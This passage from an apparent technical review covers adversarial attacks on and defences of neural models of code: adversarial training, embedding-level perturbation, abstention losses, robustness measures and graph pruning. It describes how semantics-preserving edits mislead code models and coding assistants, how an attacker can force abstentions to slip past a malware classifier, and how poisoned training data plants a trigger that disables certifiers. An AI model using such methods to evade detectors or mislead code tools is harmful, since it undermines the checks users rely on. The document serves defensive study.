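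They trained five networks. The LSTM reads the nodes of the syntax tree in sequence. DeepTyper does the same but has an extra layer that connects all variables with the same name. GCN, GGNN and GNT are graph neural networks that work on a program graph.

For each example, the attack drew a random rate of change and altered each eligible place in the program with that probability. It used no gradients. Training tried 20 such sets of changes per example, with new ones in every pass through the data. Renaming took a tenth of a second per pass over the training set, because the code could swap names directly in the arrays of numbers that the network takes as input. Structural changes took 7 seconds per pass, because the code first had to turn the arrays back into programs.

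For testing, they raised the number of attempts to 1,300 per prediction, of which 1,000 changed only names and similar words and 300 also changed the program's structure. The table gives the median accuracy and robustness of three training runs, in percent.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, ordinary training | Robustness, adversarial training |
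|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 87.5 | 44.9 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| GCN | 82.6 | 81.9 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| GNT | 89.3 | 88.3 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| GGNN | 86.7 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 57.9 |

The gains in robustness range from 0.2 to 7 points. For GCN and DeepTyper, the variation between training runs was about as large as the gain or larger, so those two may not have improved. Every network lost a little accuracy. Even the best result leaves about 42% of predictions open to attack. Bielik and Vechev then combined adversarial training with abstention and with removing edges from the program graph, which helped more than adversarial training alone.

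### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Method naming | Type prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one method | a whole file of up to 3,000 tokens |
| Permitted changes | eight semantics-preserving transformations | label-preserving changes, including new constants and arguments |
| Search in training | one transformation, words chosen by gradient | 20 random sets of changes |
| Search in testing | the same, or 10 sequences of five transformations | 1,300 random sets of changes |
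| Score | F1 after the attack | share of predictions that no attempt turned wrong |

The difference in scoring alone could explain much of the gap. A prediction in the type experiment counts as robust only if it survives all 1,300 attempts, while F1 is more forgiving because it gives partial credit. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of causing a mistake, a prediction would survive with probability 0.996^1300, or about 0.5%. If training halved that chance to 0.2%, the probability of survival would rise to only 7.4%. This is a rough picture, since real attempts aren't independent and some predictions are much more fragile than others, but a modest gain on this measure can hide a considerable change in the network.

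The type predictors also had to learn to ignore more changes. Bielik and Vechev mostly blame the fact that their networks process the entire program, so an edit anywhere can disturb every prediction in it. Unlike the attacker in the naming experiment, theirs could also replace numbers and strings or pass extra arguments to a function.

Results can also depend on how closely the attack used in training matches the one used in testing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same transformations and the same gradient method for both. The type predictors faced 65 times as many attempts in testing as in training. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise which of 204 programmers had written a C++ file, and defended it against an attack that searches through a tree of possible rewrites. The full attack was too slow for training, so they cut the search depth from 25 to 5 and the number of random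 trials at each point from 50 to 10, and generated new adversarial examples only once per pass through the data. Training still took over 20 days, compared with less than 12 hours for the undefended network.

The defended network was correct about 60% of the time against the weakened attack used in training, but only 25.1% of the time against the full attack. The training figures therefore made the defence look more than twice as good as it was. Still, it did far better than the undefended network, which was correct only 0.9% of the time against the full attack. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary code by almost 12 points.

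A better search for the worst change can improve adversarial training as well as robustness testing. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues developed an attack that chooses both where to alter a program and what to put there. Against a seq2seq model, it was 52% more effective than the best earlier method, and training on its examples produced more robust models.

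The two experiments from 2020 are therefore compatible. Adversarial training seems to protect a model against many of the harmful changes, but seldom all of them. That may be enough for a tool that only has to cope with ordinary edits. The stricter test is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, and the gains on that test were small.

### Moving the attack into the embeddings

Much of the cost comes from having to produce a real program at every step. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoided this with a method called SPACE, which alters the embeddings instead. For each identifier i, it keeps a shift δ_i and moves it in the direction that raises the loss:

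δ_i ← Π( δ_i + η · g_i / ‖g_i‖ ).

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and Π scales the shift down if its length exceeds a limit ε. After several of these steps, the network trains on the shifted embeddings.

Adversarial training on embeddings was already common for ordinary text, where it typically shifts the embedding of every word. Li and colleagues argue that programs need two restrictions. Keywords keep their original embeddings, because even a small shift might turn one construct into another and change the correct answer. Every occurrence of an identifier gets the same shift, because a variable has the same name wherever it appears.

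They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT to detect defective functions, a yes-or-no task, and attacked it with two of the renaming attacks, MHM and ALERT. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | MHM success rate | ALERT success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 55.2 | 77.0 |
| Augmentation with altered programs | 63.5 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| Worst shift, all tokens | 64.5 | 52.4 | 73.5 |
| Random shift, identifiers only | 65.1 | 50.3 | 69.5 |
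| Worst shift, identifiers only (SPACE) | 66.1 | 44.3 | 65.9 |

Random shifts restricted to identifiers did better than worst-case shifts applied to everything, so on this task disturbing the right part of the program mattered more than finding the worst disturbance. SPACE did both and performed best. Plain augmentation hardly helped against attacks and slightly lowered accuracy. Li's group notes that Ramakrishnan and colleagues also saw augmentation hurt performance.

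SPACE is quick and did not reduce accuracy, but its protection is limited. Multiplying accuracy by the share of correct answers that survive ALERT gives 14.8% for the ordinary model and 22.6% for SPACE. Under attack, the SPACE model is therefore still wrong on more than three quarters of the test programs. One reason may be that the shifts only approximate renaming. They reach points that don't correspond to any name, while many real names lie farther away than ε.

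The other tests went better. In code search, a model ranks pieces of code by how well they match a query in English. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, in which each query scores 1 if the right code comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. Li and colleagues altered the code with three of the most damaging transformations from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. On a scale of 0 to 100, ordinary GraphCodeBERT's average score across six programming languages fell by 6.6 points, while the score of the version trained with SPACE fell by 2.1.

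Deciding what a model should ignore is harder in authorship attribution, because the programmer's style is the evidence. An attacker can disguise a file by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, but a model that ignored such habits would have little evidence left for identifying the author. In *RoPGen*, Li, Chen and colleagues approached this problem by transforming coding style automatically.

### Changes the model has not seen

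A defender can train only on the transformations they have thought of. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested models on transformations that were not used in training. They point out that when earlier researchers used different transformations for training and testing, the two were usually similar, such as two ways of choosing new variable names.

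They tested six vulnerability detectors, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, using 11 semantics-preserving transformations, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters, and inserting comments or code that never runs. For each pair of transformations, they trained a detector on data altered by one and tested it on data altered by the other.

Altering only the test data lowered the detectors' accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on one dataset and their F1 by an average of 4.3 points on another. The averages are low because some of the transformations, such as adding white space, had almost no effect. Defining an extra function and calling it lowered accuracy on the first dataset by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector. Training on the same transformation used in the test data recovered 69% of the loss on the first dataset and 66% on the second. Training on a different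 one increased the losses to 3.2 and 5.9 points.

Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors overfit to whatever the training transformation introduced. But their experiment may exaggerate the effect, because they applied the transformation to every function in the training set. The detector never saw the same kind of code both with and without it, so nothing in training pushed it to ignore the transformation. When they gave each training function a random choice from all the transformations except the one in the test, the detectors recovered some of the lost accuracy. Even this result is hard to interpret, since some of the transformations were similar and a detector might have trained on a near copy of the one left out. They also used fixed transformations and did not search for the worst change, so the experiment tests augmentation more than adversarial training in the full sense.

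In another experiment, Risse and Böhme paired vulnerable functions with the versions in which developers had fixed the flaw. A detector should change its answer between the two, but detectors trained in the ordinary way were right only 43.4% of the time on average, worse than a coin toss. Adversarial training would not fix this, because it teaches a model which differences to ignore, and these models had missed a difference that mattered. Noisy data may be partly responsible, since Risse and Böhme checked by hand 100 functions labelled vulnerable and could confirm only 68.

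#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tests models on four other transformations, which rewrite conditions, loops and comparisons. Most models got worse, but UniXcoder performed about the same. The study attributes this to UniXcoder's pre-training, which teaches the network to give matching inputs similar vectors. In Risse and Böhme's experiments, however, UniXcoder had the largest average loss of the six detectors on the first dataset, 4.3 points, and was unusually sensitive to an inserted comment. The two studies prepared their data differently, but the contrast suggests that a model can be robust to one family of harmless edits but not another.

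The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* still describes adversarial training through data augmentation as the main defence against altered code. It also warns that the resulting robustness may not extend to new attack strategies, and that badly balanced transformations may make the model worse on real code.

Training on a wider range of changes seems to help. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) introduces Strike, an attack that changes both names and structure. Models were fine-tuned on examples from one attack and tested against several. For vulnerability detection, training on Strike's examples gave the best protection against every attack. For clone detection, some models did best against the attack they had trained on, while those trained on Strike held up well against all attacks. Training on Strike's examples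 did not noticeably harm performance on clean code.

But those tests used fixed sets of adversarial programs, and a real attacker can search for new ones once the defended model is in use. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tested this with an attack that alters code so that a code search model rates it as a closer match to a query. Fine-tuning for robustness alone reduced the effect of the attack, but it also cut the share of queries with the right code among the top five results from 88.0% to 42.6%. A mix of robust and ordinary fine-tuning preserved search quality and made the model resistant to the old adversarial examples. But the fine-tuned model was still highly vulnerable when the researchers ran the attack on it again, and the new adversarial examples also fooled other models.

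This is a more serious problem than a missing transformation, because the attacker was using the same method as before. The fine-tuned model had learned to withstand particular examples, and the search found others. This is why the min-max formula requires a new search after every update. Fine-tuning on a fixed collection of adversarial programs omits these repeated searches.

*SemRep* (2026) presents a code-editing model trained explicitly to rewrite programs without changing what they do. It was less susceptible to such rewrites than the best existing model on an editing benchmark. The test changes were of the same broad kind as those in training, though, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar ones.

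The variety of code that large language models see in pre-training is unlikely to make them robust without special training. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), transformations taken from real changes in software repositories misled agents built on frontier models, even though code models train extensively on this kind of material. The paper concludes that data-driven remedies, such as pre-training with augmentation, are not effective. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because pre-training exposes a model to many versions of code but doesn't search for the version that the model handles worst and train on that one.

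## Letting the model decline to answer

The JavaScript function `(a, b) => a + b` returns a number if the caller passes two numbers and a string if the caller passes two strings, so neither a person nor a neural network can tell the type of `a` from this line alone. A type predictor that must always choose a label will guess, probably from weak clues such as parameter names, which an attacker can change.

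Abstention lets the model decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Bielik and Vechev argue that this suits code. Many properties that models of code predict are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine them correctly for every program, and hand-written analysis tools only approximate them. Models also often see a snippet without the rest of the program. Learning to recognise such cases should be easier than learning to label them all correctly. Abstention also makes the model easier to defend against attacks, because it only has to avoid wrong answers in the cases it declines.

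A confidence threshold doesn't stop attacks by itself. In Bielik and Vechev's running example, a threshold of 0.9 accepts five of twelve predictions, all correct. After `hex` is changed to `color`, wrong answers for the parameter and the call to `substring` each have a probability of 0.9. The variable `v` and the call to `parseInt` keep their correct labels, but their probabilities fall from 1.0 to 0.4 and 0.6. The same threshold would now accept two wrong answers and reject two correct ones. Code2vec's mistakes under attack had even higher confidence, at 99.97% in the sorting example. Bielik and Vechev therefore combined abstention with adversarial training.

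### Prediction as a bet

They took their loss from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, who treat classification as betting on a horse race. The network gets one extra output for "abstain", so a type predictor with nine labels has ten outputs, whose probabilities add up to 1. The loss on one example is

loss = −log(p · o + p_abstain),

where p is the probability given to the correct label and o is its payoff.

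The model's probabilities work like a gambler's bets. The gambler splits one unit of money between the horses, which stand for the possible answers, and a reserve, which stands for declining to answer. The bet on the winning horse is multiplied by o, the reserve is returned unchanged, and the other bets are lost. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the money the gambler has left, so keeping the whole unit in reserve gives a loss of 0.

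Suppose a label is correct with probability q. The gambler stakes b on it and keeps 1 − b. On average, the logarithm of the money left is

G(b) = q · log(1 + b(o − 1)) + (1 − q) · log(1 − b),

and minimising the loss means making G as large as possible. Its slope is

q(o − 1) / (1 + b(o − 1)) − (1 − q) / (1 − b).

At b = 0 the slope equals qo − 1, so a small bet helps only if q exceeds 1/o. When it does, setting the slope to zero gives the best stake:

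b = (qo − 1) / (o − 1).

With o = 2 and q = 0.9, the best stake is 0.8, which leaves the gambler with 1.8 units if the label is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the gambler staked everything, one time in ten they would have nothing left and the loss would be infinite.

| Chance that the label is right | Stake at o = 2 | Stake at o = 1.25 | Stake at o = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
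| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Lowering the payoff makes the network decline to answer more often. The formula is exact for payoffs between 1 and 2. At higher payoffs, small bets on other labels can also be worthwhile as a hedge.

Liu and colleagues show that the payoff o is only useful between 1 and the number of labels. If o is larger than the number of labels, betting equally on every label always returns more than the amount bet, so there is no reason to hold any money back. If o is below 1, even a bet placed entirely on the correct label loses money.

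When o = 1, the loss can't fall below 0 because p + p_abstain can't exceed 1. A network that abstains on every example reaches that minimum. Its loss is as low as that of a network that gets everything right, and training can find it far more easily. In practice, training can produce a network that always abstains even when o is well above 1. When Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this happened with any payoff o below 6.3. They avoided it by using the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

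Bielik and Vechev instead lower the payoff gradually. They start with o equal to the number of labels, so that abstaining has no advantage, and train for a while. They then reduce o to 1 over a fixed number of passes and continue at 1 until training settles. By then the network is nearly certain of many labels, and continuing to predict those adds almost nothing to the loss, while it gradually shifts towards abstaining on doubtful cases. They reduce o all the way to 1 only if they want no mistakes. For a lower target accuracy, they stop slightly above 1, just before the network would abstain on everything.

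The threshold h is not used in training. The trained model's confidence is 1 − p_abstain, and it answers only if this is at least h. Bielik and Vechev set h so that the answers reach the accuracy they want. Suppose the network gives 0.72 to "string", 0.08 to the other types together, and 0.20 to "abstain". Its confidence is 0.80, so it declines if h is 0.9. If h is 0.75, it answers "string", and rescaling the probabilities without the abstain output raises that label to 0.90. The same trained network can therefore be used with different thresholds, with a higher one where mistakes are more serious.

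Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of inputs on which the model gives an answer. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' method cut the error rate from 6.12% at full coverage to 0.66% at 80% coverage. Using an ordinary network's largest probability as its confidence gave an error rate of 1.05% at 80% coverage, and the two methods were nearly equal at 70%. Most of the benefit on unaltered images therefore came from declining the hardest cases, whichever method was used to identify them.

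### Almost no mistakes, and few answers

In their strictest experiment, Bielik and Vechev set the target accuracy to 100%. The graph network GNT then answered about 29% of the test cases and got 99.93% of those answers right. Its robustness was 99.98%, meaning that the search for harmful changes produced a wrong answer in 0.02% of all cases. These results come from a chain of seven models that also used adversarial training and a reduced program graph, so they aren't due to abstention alone.

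The few mistakes on unaltered code came from programs with structures that neither the training set nor the permitted changes covered. A threshold that removes every mistake on familiar programs may still miss mistakes on programs with new structures.

Robustness counts an abstention as a success, so the 99.98% figure doesn't measure how many useful answers survive. Of GNT's correct answers, 90% stayed correct under every change tried, and changes could turn the other 10% into abstentions. GNT therefore stayed correct throughout the attack on about 26% of all cases (0.293 × 0.90). The table compares this with adversarial training alone, where the model always answers. Its figures are percentages of all test cases, and the rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

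| Model | Always answered correctly | Correct, but attacker can force abstention | Declined from the start, never wrong | Wrong, or attacker can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, adversarial training alone | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GNT, strict setting | 26.4 | 2.9 | 70.6 | 0.02 |
| GGNN, adversarial training alone | 57.9 | 0 | 0 | 42.1 |
| GGNN, strict setting | 23.1 | 7.3 | 68.3 | 1.0 |

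The strict setting nearly eliminated wrong answers, but it also roughly halved the number of right answers that an attacker couldn't change. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A missing type in an editor is a small nuisance, while a tool that automatically rewrites code based on a wrong type could introduce a bug.

Undecidable or ambiguous cases can't explain most of the abstentions. The ordinary GNT was right on 89.3% of the same test cases, so on at least 60% of all cases, the ordinary GNT was right and the strict model abstained. The strict model abstained on these because its target allowed no errors and the network couldn't separate them reliably enough from the cases it would have got wrong.

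### Counting abstentions fairly

A model that abstains on every input is 100% robust but useless, so any report of robustness with abstention should also give the coverage, the share of inputs the model answers. Coverage on unaltered code is not quite enough, because an attacker can make the model abstain on inputs it would otherwise answer. The share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack accounts for these lost answers.

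*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a measure that closes the loophole differently. A case counts as a success only if the model answers the original input correctly and, on every altered version, either answers correctly or abstains. Abstaining on the original input counts as an error, so a model that never answers scores zero. The strict GNT scores 29.3% by this measure, because it answered 29.3% of the original inputs correctly and none of the changes tried made it answer any of those incorrectly.

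The same model can thus score 99.98%, 29.3% or 26.4%, depending on the measure. Tramèr's measure is strict for a model of code, because it counts "I can't tell" as a mistake even for the function `(a, b) => a + b`. But it suits comparisons between a model that abstains and one that always answers, and by that measure GNT did better with adversarial training alone, at 50.0%.

### When the attacker wants silence

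Suppose a company scans every file with a malware classifier and allows files on which the classifier abstains. A malware writer can then get a file through by causing an abstention, without having it labeled "benign". If the company blocks those files instead, an attacker can disrupt its work by making the classifier abstain on harmless ones. If it sends them to human reviewers, an attacker can flood the reviewers with files.

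In the strict experiment, forcing an abstention was much easier than forcing a mistake. Changes to the code could make GNT abstain on 10% of the cases it had answered correctly, and GGNN on 24%, but they turned practically none of the correct answers into wrong ones. GNT already abstained on about 71% of ordinary cases, so an abstention couldn't serve as a sign of attack.

*XOXO* (2025), an attack on AI coding assistants, suggests how an attacker might make a language model abstain. In its experiments, when two behaviour-preserving edits each lowered a model's confidence in a piece of code, applying both tended to lower it further than either alone. The effect was statistically very strong on two code generation datasets. *XOXO* uses this effect to search greedily for edits that mislead the assistant, but an attacker could instead stop the search as soon as the confidence fell below an abstention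 threshold.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies forced abstention directly, though not on models of code. The target systems answer only when they can prove that no small change to the input would alter the prediction, and otherwise hand the case to a fallback such as a human operator. The attackers poisoned 1% of the training data to plant a trigger that made the proofs fail, which reduced the share of inputs with a proof by up to 95 percentage points. The proofs that the systems still produced were valid, but the fallback had to handle most inputs, and it may not cope if it is slower, weaker or more expensive than the model. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

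The owner of a model can abuse abstention too. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a training method that lowers a model's confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its predictions accurate, which would let an institution turn away certain people and claim to be acting cautiously. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit that checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the audit can miss the manipulation if its test data doesn't include the affected inputs.

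### What abstention can achieve in theory

Abstention might let a model answer ordinary programs and decline any that an attacker has altered. Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, this is at most slightly easier than labelling the altered programs correctly. A model that withstands changes up to a distance ε by abstaining can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 and always answers.

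An attacker changes an input x to x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. If the abstaining model answers x̂, that answer is right, and the classifier built from it returns that answer. If the model abstains, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the model does answer, and returns that answer. The search always succeeds because x itself is within range and the model answers x. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the model's answer there must also be right. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

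Tramèr's examples are images, for which the search would take far too long. But the proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and for code the search is sometimes practical. If distance is the number of renamed variables, a model that withstands two renamings by abstaining can be turned into a classifier that withstands one. For a method with five variables and a list of 1,500 possible names, the classifier has to try at most 7,500 programs, provided the original names are on the list.

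If an attacker can make any number of changes, and each of them can be undone, there is no distance limit to halve. A classifier that always answers can search through all the equivalent versions of a program until it finds one that the abstaining model answers. Abstention may therefore save a great deal of computing, but it can't make a model robust on more cases than such a classifier.

The theorem also gives a quick test of whether a published result is believable. Tramèr applied it to 14 detection methods for images, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One method was claimed to have 75% success against changes up to a distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% success at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed only 30%. Such claims usually arose because researchers had tested their detector only against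 fixed attacks that took no account of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown how to bypass ten such detectors. Yefet and colleagues' test of a filter for strange variable names has the same weakness.

The strict GNT passes the test because its score of 29.3% on Tramèr's measure would imply a slow classifier that is robust on the same share of cases. That is below the 50.0% that a fast classifier had already reached with adversarial training alone.

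#### Guarantees against arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped the assumption that an attacker makes only small changes. Their attacker may submit any input and knows the training data, the classifier and the learning algorithm. Little can be guaranteed about a classifier that must always answer under those conditions, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit the same input repeatedly. A fixed rule for abstaining doesn't help if it accepts that input.

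The Rejectron algorithm looks at a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. It first trains a classifier h in the ordinary way. It then looks for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. Where the two disagree, the training data doesn't determine which is right, so Rejectron abstains. It repeats this search until it finds no more such classifiers. Rejectron needs the whole batch because a suspicious cluster of near-identical inputs produces many disagreements at once.

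Goldwasser and colleagues limit both the rate of wrong answers on the attacker's inputs and the rate of abstentions on normal ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, each rate is at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. With d = 100 and a million examples, that is about 1%. Ordinary learning theory, which assumes that test inputs resemble the training inputs, gives about d/n, or 0.01%, and they prove that the difference is unavoidable. They can't limit abstentions on the attacker's inputs, because an attacker may send only nonsense.

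For models of code, this result is mainly theoretical. The VC dimension of a large neural network is usually so high that the bound becomes useless, and Goldwasser and colleagues tested their method on handwritten letters. The guarantee also assumes that some classifier in the family is always right. If the best one errs on a share η of inputs, no method can generally push errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Checking files as a batch could still help a service that scans thousands a day, because copies of one successful attack would stand out.

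### Confidence in language models for code

Recent research on abstention for code mostly concerns ordinary mistakes, and much of it is about calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8. Selective prediction, which accepts confident answers and declines the others, instead needs right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to decline. A model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between those two values would decline all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

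In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) fine-tuned seven models, from CodeBERT to language models with seven billion parameters, to detect vulnerabilities and predict defects. They compared 13 signals of uncertainty, including the largest probability, the gap between the top two labels, and the disagreement among separately trained copies of a model. No signal was reliable across both tasks and all models.

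They also applied three standard methods that recalibrate a trained model. With entropy as the signal, one of them reduced CodeBERT's average gap between confidence and accuracy on vulnerability detection from 12.9% to 2.2%. Selective prediction hardly changed: the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, stayed near 0.754. Since CodeBERT's overall accuracy was 63.3%, declining cases at random would score about 0.633, and declining every wrong answer before any right one would score about 0.92. Entropy therefore achieved roughly 40% of the possible gain over random.

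This is expected, because the usual recalibration methods rescale the confidence without changing the order of the predictions. At 80% coverage, the model accepts the same 80% as before. Isotonic regression, one of the three methods, can make selection worse by giving many predictions the same score, so that any cutoff among them is arbitrary. Confident mistakes, which are what an attacker tries to produce, stay among the accepted answers.

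Confidence estimates may work better with a different input. In *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang trained a small predictor on the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. With this predictor, two seven-billion-parameter models were more than 90% accurate on defect prediction at 80% coverage. Models of the same two families were 78 to 80% accurate at full coverage in *Beyond Confidence*. Most of the framework is still a plan, but it would also pass declined cases to program analysis tools, which could settle some of them without a person.

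Confidence is harder to define when a model writes code, because one wrong token can break a long, otherwise correct program. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on program repair, vulnerability repair and code refinement. Confidence scores that focus on smaller parts of the output were better calibrated than a single score for the whole sequence, presumably because a repair often depends on a few edited tokens.

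Generated code, unlike a predicted label, can be run and tested. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation*, create tests by fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. They use the results to decide when the generator should abstain, with a theoretical limit on the share of incorrect programs among those it returns. If the requested limit cannot be met, the method reports the lowest one it can support.

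However, code that passes tests can still be insecure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work compared confidence with functional correctness or performance on general tasks, and that developers may trust insecure code because the model's output seems confident. *Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk* puts a limit on both incorrect and insecure code. Its system generates eight candidates for a task and groups them by whether they pass the tests and a security scan. It returns code only if the largest group that passes both is big enough. The experiment used only thirteen prompts, so it is an early demonstration.

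None of these systems for calibration or selective generation appears to have been tested against an attacker who edits the input to raise or lower the model's confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang leave adversarial code changes and robustness testing of their framework to future work. The statistical limits on wrong answers generally assume that new tasks resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker who chooses the tasks can break that assumption. The strict type-prediction experiment of 2020 therefore remains the most direct evidence on how well abstention works when a model of code is attacked, but it covers only one task with nine labels and small networks.

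## Learning which parts of the program matter

The call `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` returns a number no matter what its arguments are called, and anyone who knows JavaScript can tell this from the function's name. But in Bielik and Vechev's running example, renaming `hex` to `color` greatly reduced the type predictor's confidence that the call returns a number.

That network processes the whole file, so an edit anywhere can affect any prediction. Suppose a file contains 300 names, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having some replacement that would break a given prediction. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one name has such a replacement is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. If only five names could influence the prediction, the probability would be about 0.5%.

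More training data doesn't seem to teach a network to ignore the irrelevant parts of a file. In the first draft of their paper, Bielik and Vechev trained the graph network GNT on ten times as many programs. Its accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.4%, but its robustness fell slightly, from 54.9% to 54.4%. Representing the program as a graph isn't enough either. In the final paper, GNT with ordinary training was only slightly more robust than an LSTM.

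Representation refinement deletes edges from the program graph before the network processes it. Information in a graph neural network moves only along edges, so renaming a node with no path to the predicted node can't change the prediction, whatever the new name is and however the network was trained.

The goal is to find a rule α that keeps as few edges as possible without making the predictions worse:

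minimise Σ |α(x)| subject to Σ J(θ, α(x), y) ≈ Σ J(θ, x, y),

where |α(x)| is the number of edges left in program x, J is the loss, and both sums run over the training examples.

### Why the rule must be local

Bielik and Vechev start from the syntax tree and add edges between uses of the same variable and between each `return` statement and its function. Information can travel both ways along every edge at first, but refinement may remove one direction.

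The rule α is a list of edge features to keep, so edges with the same feature are kept or dropped together. Each feature has three parts: the kind of edge, the syntactic category of the node where it starts, and the syntactic category of the node where it ends. These categories, such as `Identifier` or `BinaryExpression`, are unrelated to the data types that the model predicts.

A local rule depends only on an edge and its two ends, so edits elsewhere can't change whether the edge is kept. A rule that used the whole program would be more flexible, and a second neural network might do this well. But renaming `hex` could then change which edges the network kept, and the prediction would again depend on the entire file.

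The rule also ignores the names and constants stored in the nodes. Bielik and Vechev give regularisation as the reason, because a simpler rule is less likely to fit quirks of the training programs. Another benefit is that renaming a variable or replacing a constant with one of the same category can never bring back a deleted edge.

But local rules are coarse. A rule that keeps the edge from an identifier to a call must keep every such edge in every program, including those to calls whose arguments are irrelevant.

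### Turning the choice into a flow problem

There are about 10^60 ways to choose which of 200 edge features to keep, too many to test. Bielik and Vechev instead identify the nodes that the trained network relies on, then look for the smallest set of features that keeps those nodes connected to the prediction.

They score the nodes with the gradient that an attacker would use. For each node v, they take the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's embedding e_v, add up the absolute values of its entries, and divide by the total for all nodes:

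a_v = ‖∇_{e_v} J‖₁ / Σ_u ‖∇_{e_u} J‖₁.

If one node has the gradient (0.5, −0.2), another has (0.1, 0.2) and the rest have zero, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. A high score means a small change to that node's embedding would change the loss a lot.

The next step treats the graph as a network of pipes. Every node with a score above a threshold becomes a source, which pumps out 100 times its score, rounded down to a whole number. The predicted node is the sink, where all the flow must end up. Each edge feature q has a capacity, cost_q, and the problem is to

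minimise Σ_q cost_q,

subject to 0 ≤ f_st ≤ cost_φ(s,t) for every edge from s to t,

and r_v + Σ_s f_sv = Σ_t f_vt for every node v.

Here f_st is the flow along an edge and φ(s,t) is the edge's feature. The number r_v is positive for a source, negative for the sink and zero for other nodes. The last line therefore requires all flow that enters a node or starts there to leave it, except at the sink. This is an integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. The rule drops features with a capacity of zero because they carry no flow.

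#### A small example

The paper illustrates this with a graph whose nodes have made-up categories such as A, B and D. The network makes its prediction at node 1. The gradient gives node 6 a score of 0.7 and node 1 a score of 0.3. The method leaves out node 1's own score because node 1 needs no edge to reach itself. Node 6 therefore sends out 70 units, and node 1 receives 70.

The cheapest route runs from node 6 to node 3 and on to node 1. The table shows the edges that matter here.

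| Edge | Categories | Flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 3 | D to B | 70 | kept |
| 3 → 1 | B to A | 70 | kept |
| 5 → 2 | B to A | 0 | kept, though the prediction doesn't need it |
| 1 → 2 | A to A | 0 | dropped |
| 1 → 3 | A to B | 0 | dropped |

Two features need a capacity of 70, so the total cost is 140. The edge from 5 to 2 survives because it has the same feature as the edge from 3 to 1, and a local rule treats edges with the same feature alike. Keeping it does no harm in this graph because nodes 1 and 2 are both in category A and the rule drops edges between two A nodes, so nothing that reaches node 2 can continue to node 1.

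The full problem covers all the training examples, which share the same capacities. Suppose a second program needs to send 50 units from a D node through a B node to an A node. The existing capacities are enough, so the total stays at 140. If it needs to send 90 units, both capacities must rise to 90, and the total rises to 180. The solver therefore favours features that are useful in many programs.

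This replaces the original goal with one that is easier to solve, but the two can give different results. The original goal counts edges, while the flow problem adds up capacities, so a feature found on ten thousand edges can count the same as one on a single edge. Also, keeping a path open from every high-scoring node doesn't guarantee that the loss stays the same. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so a node with a low score may still matter when its name changes completely. Further training on the reduced graph can repair some of the damage.

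### Refining and training in turns

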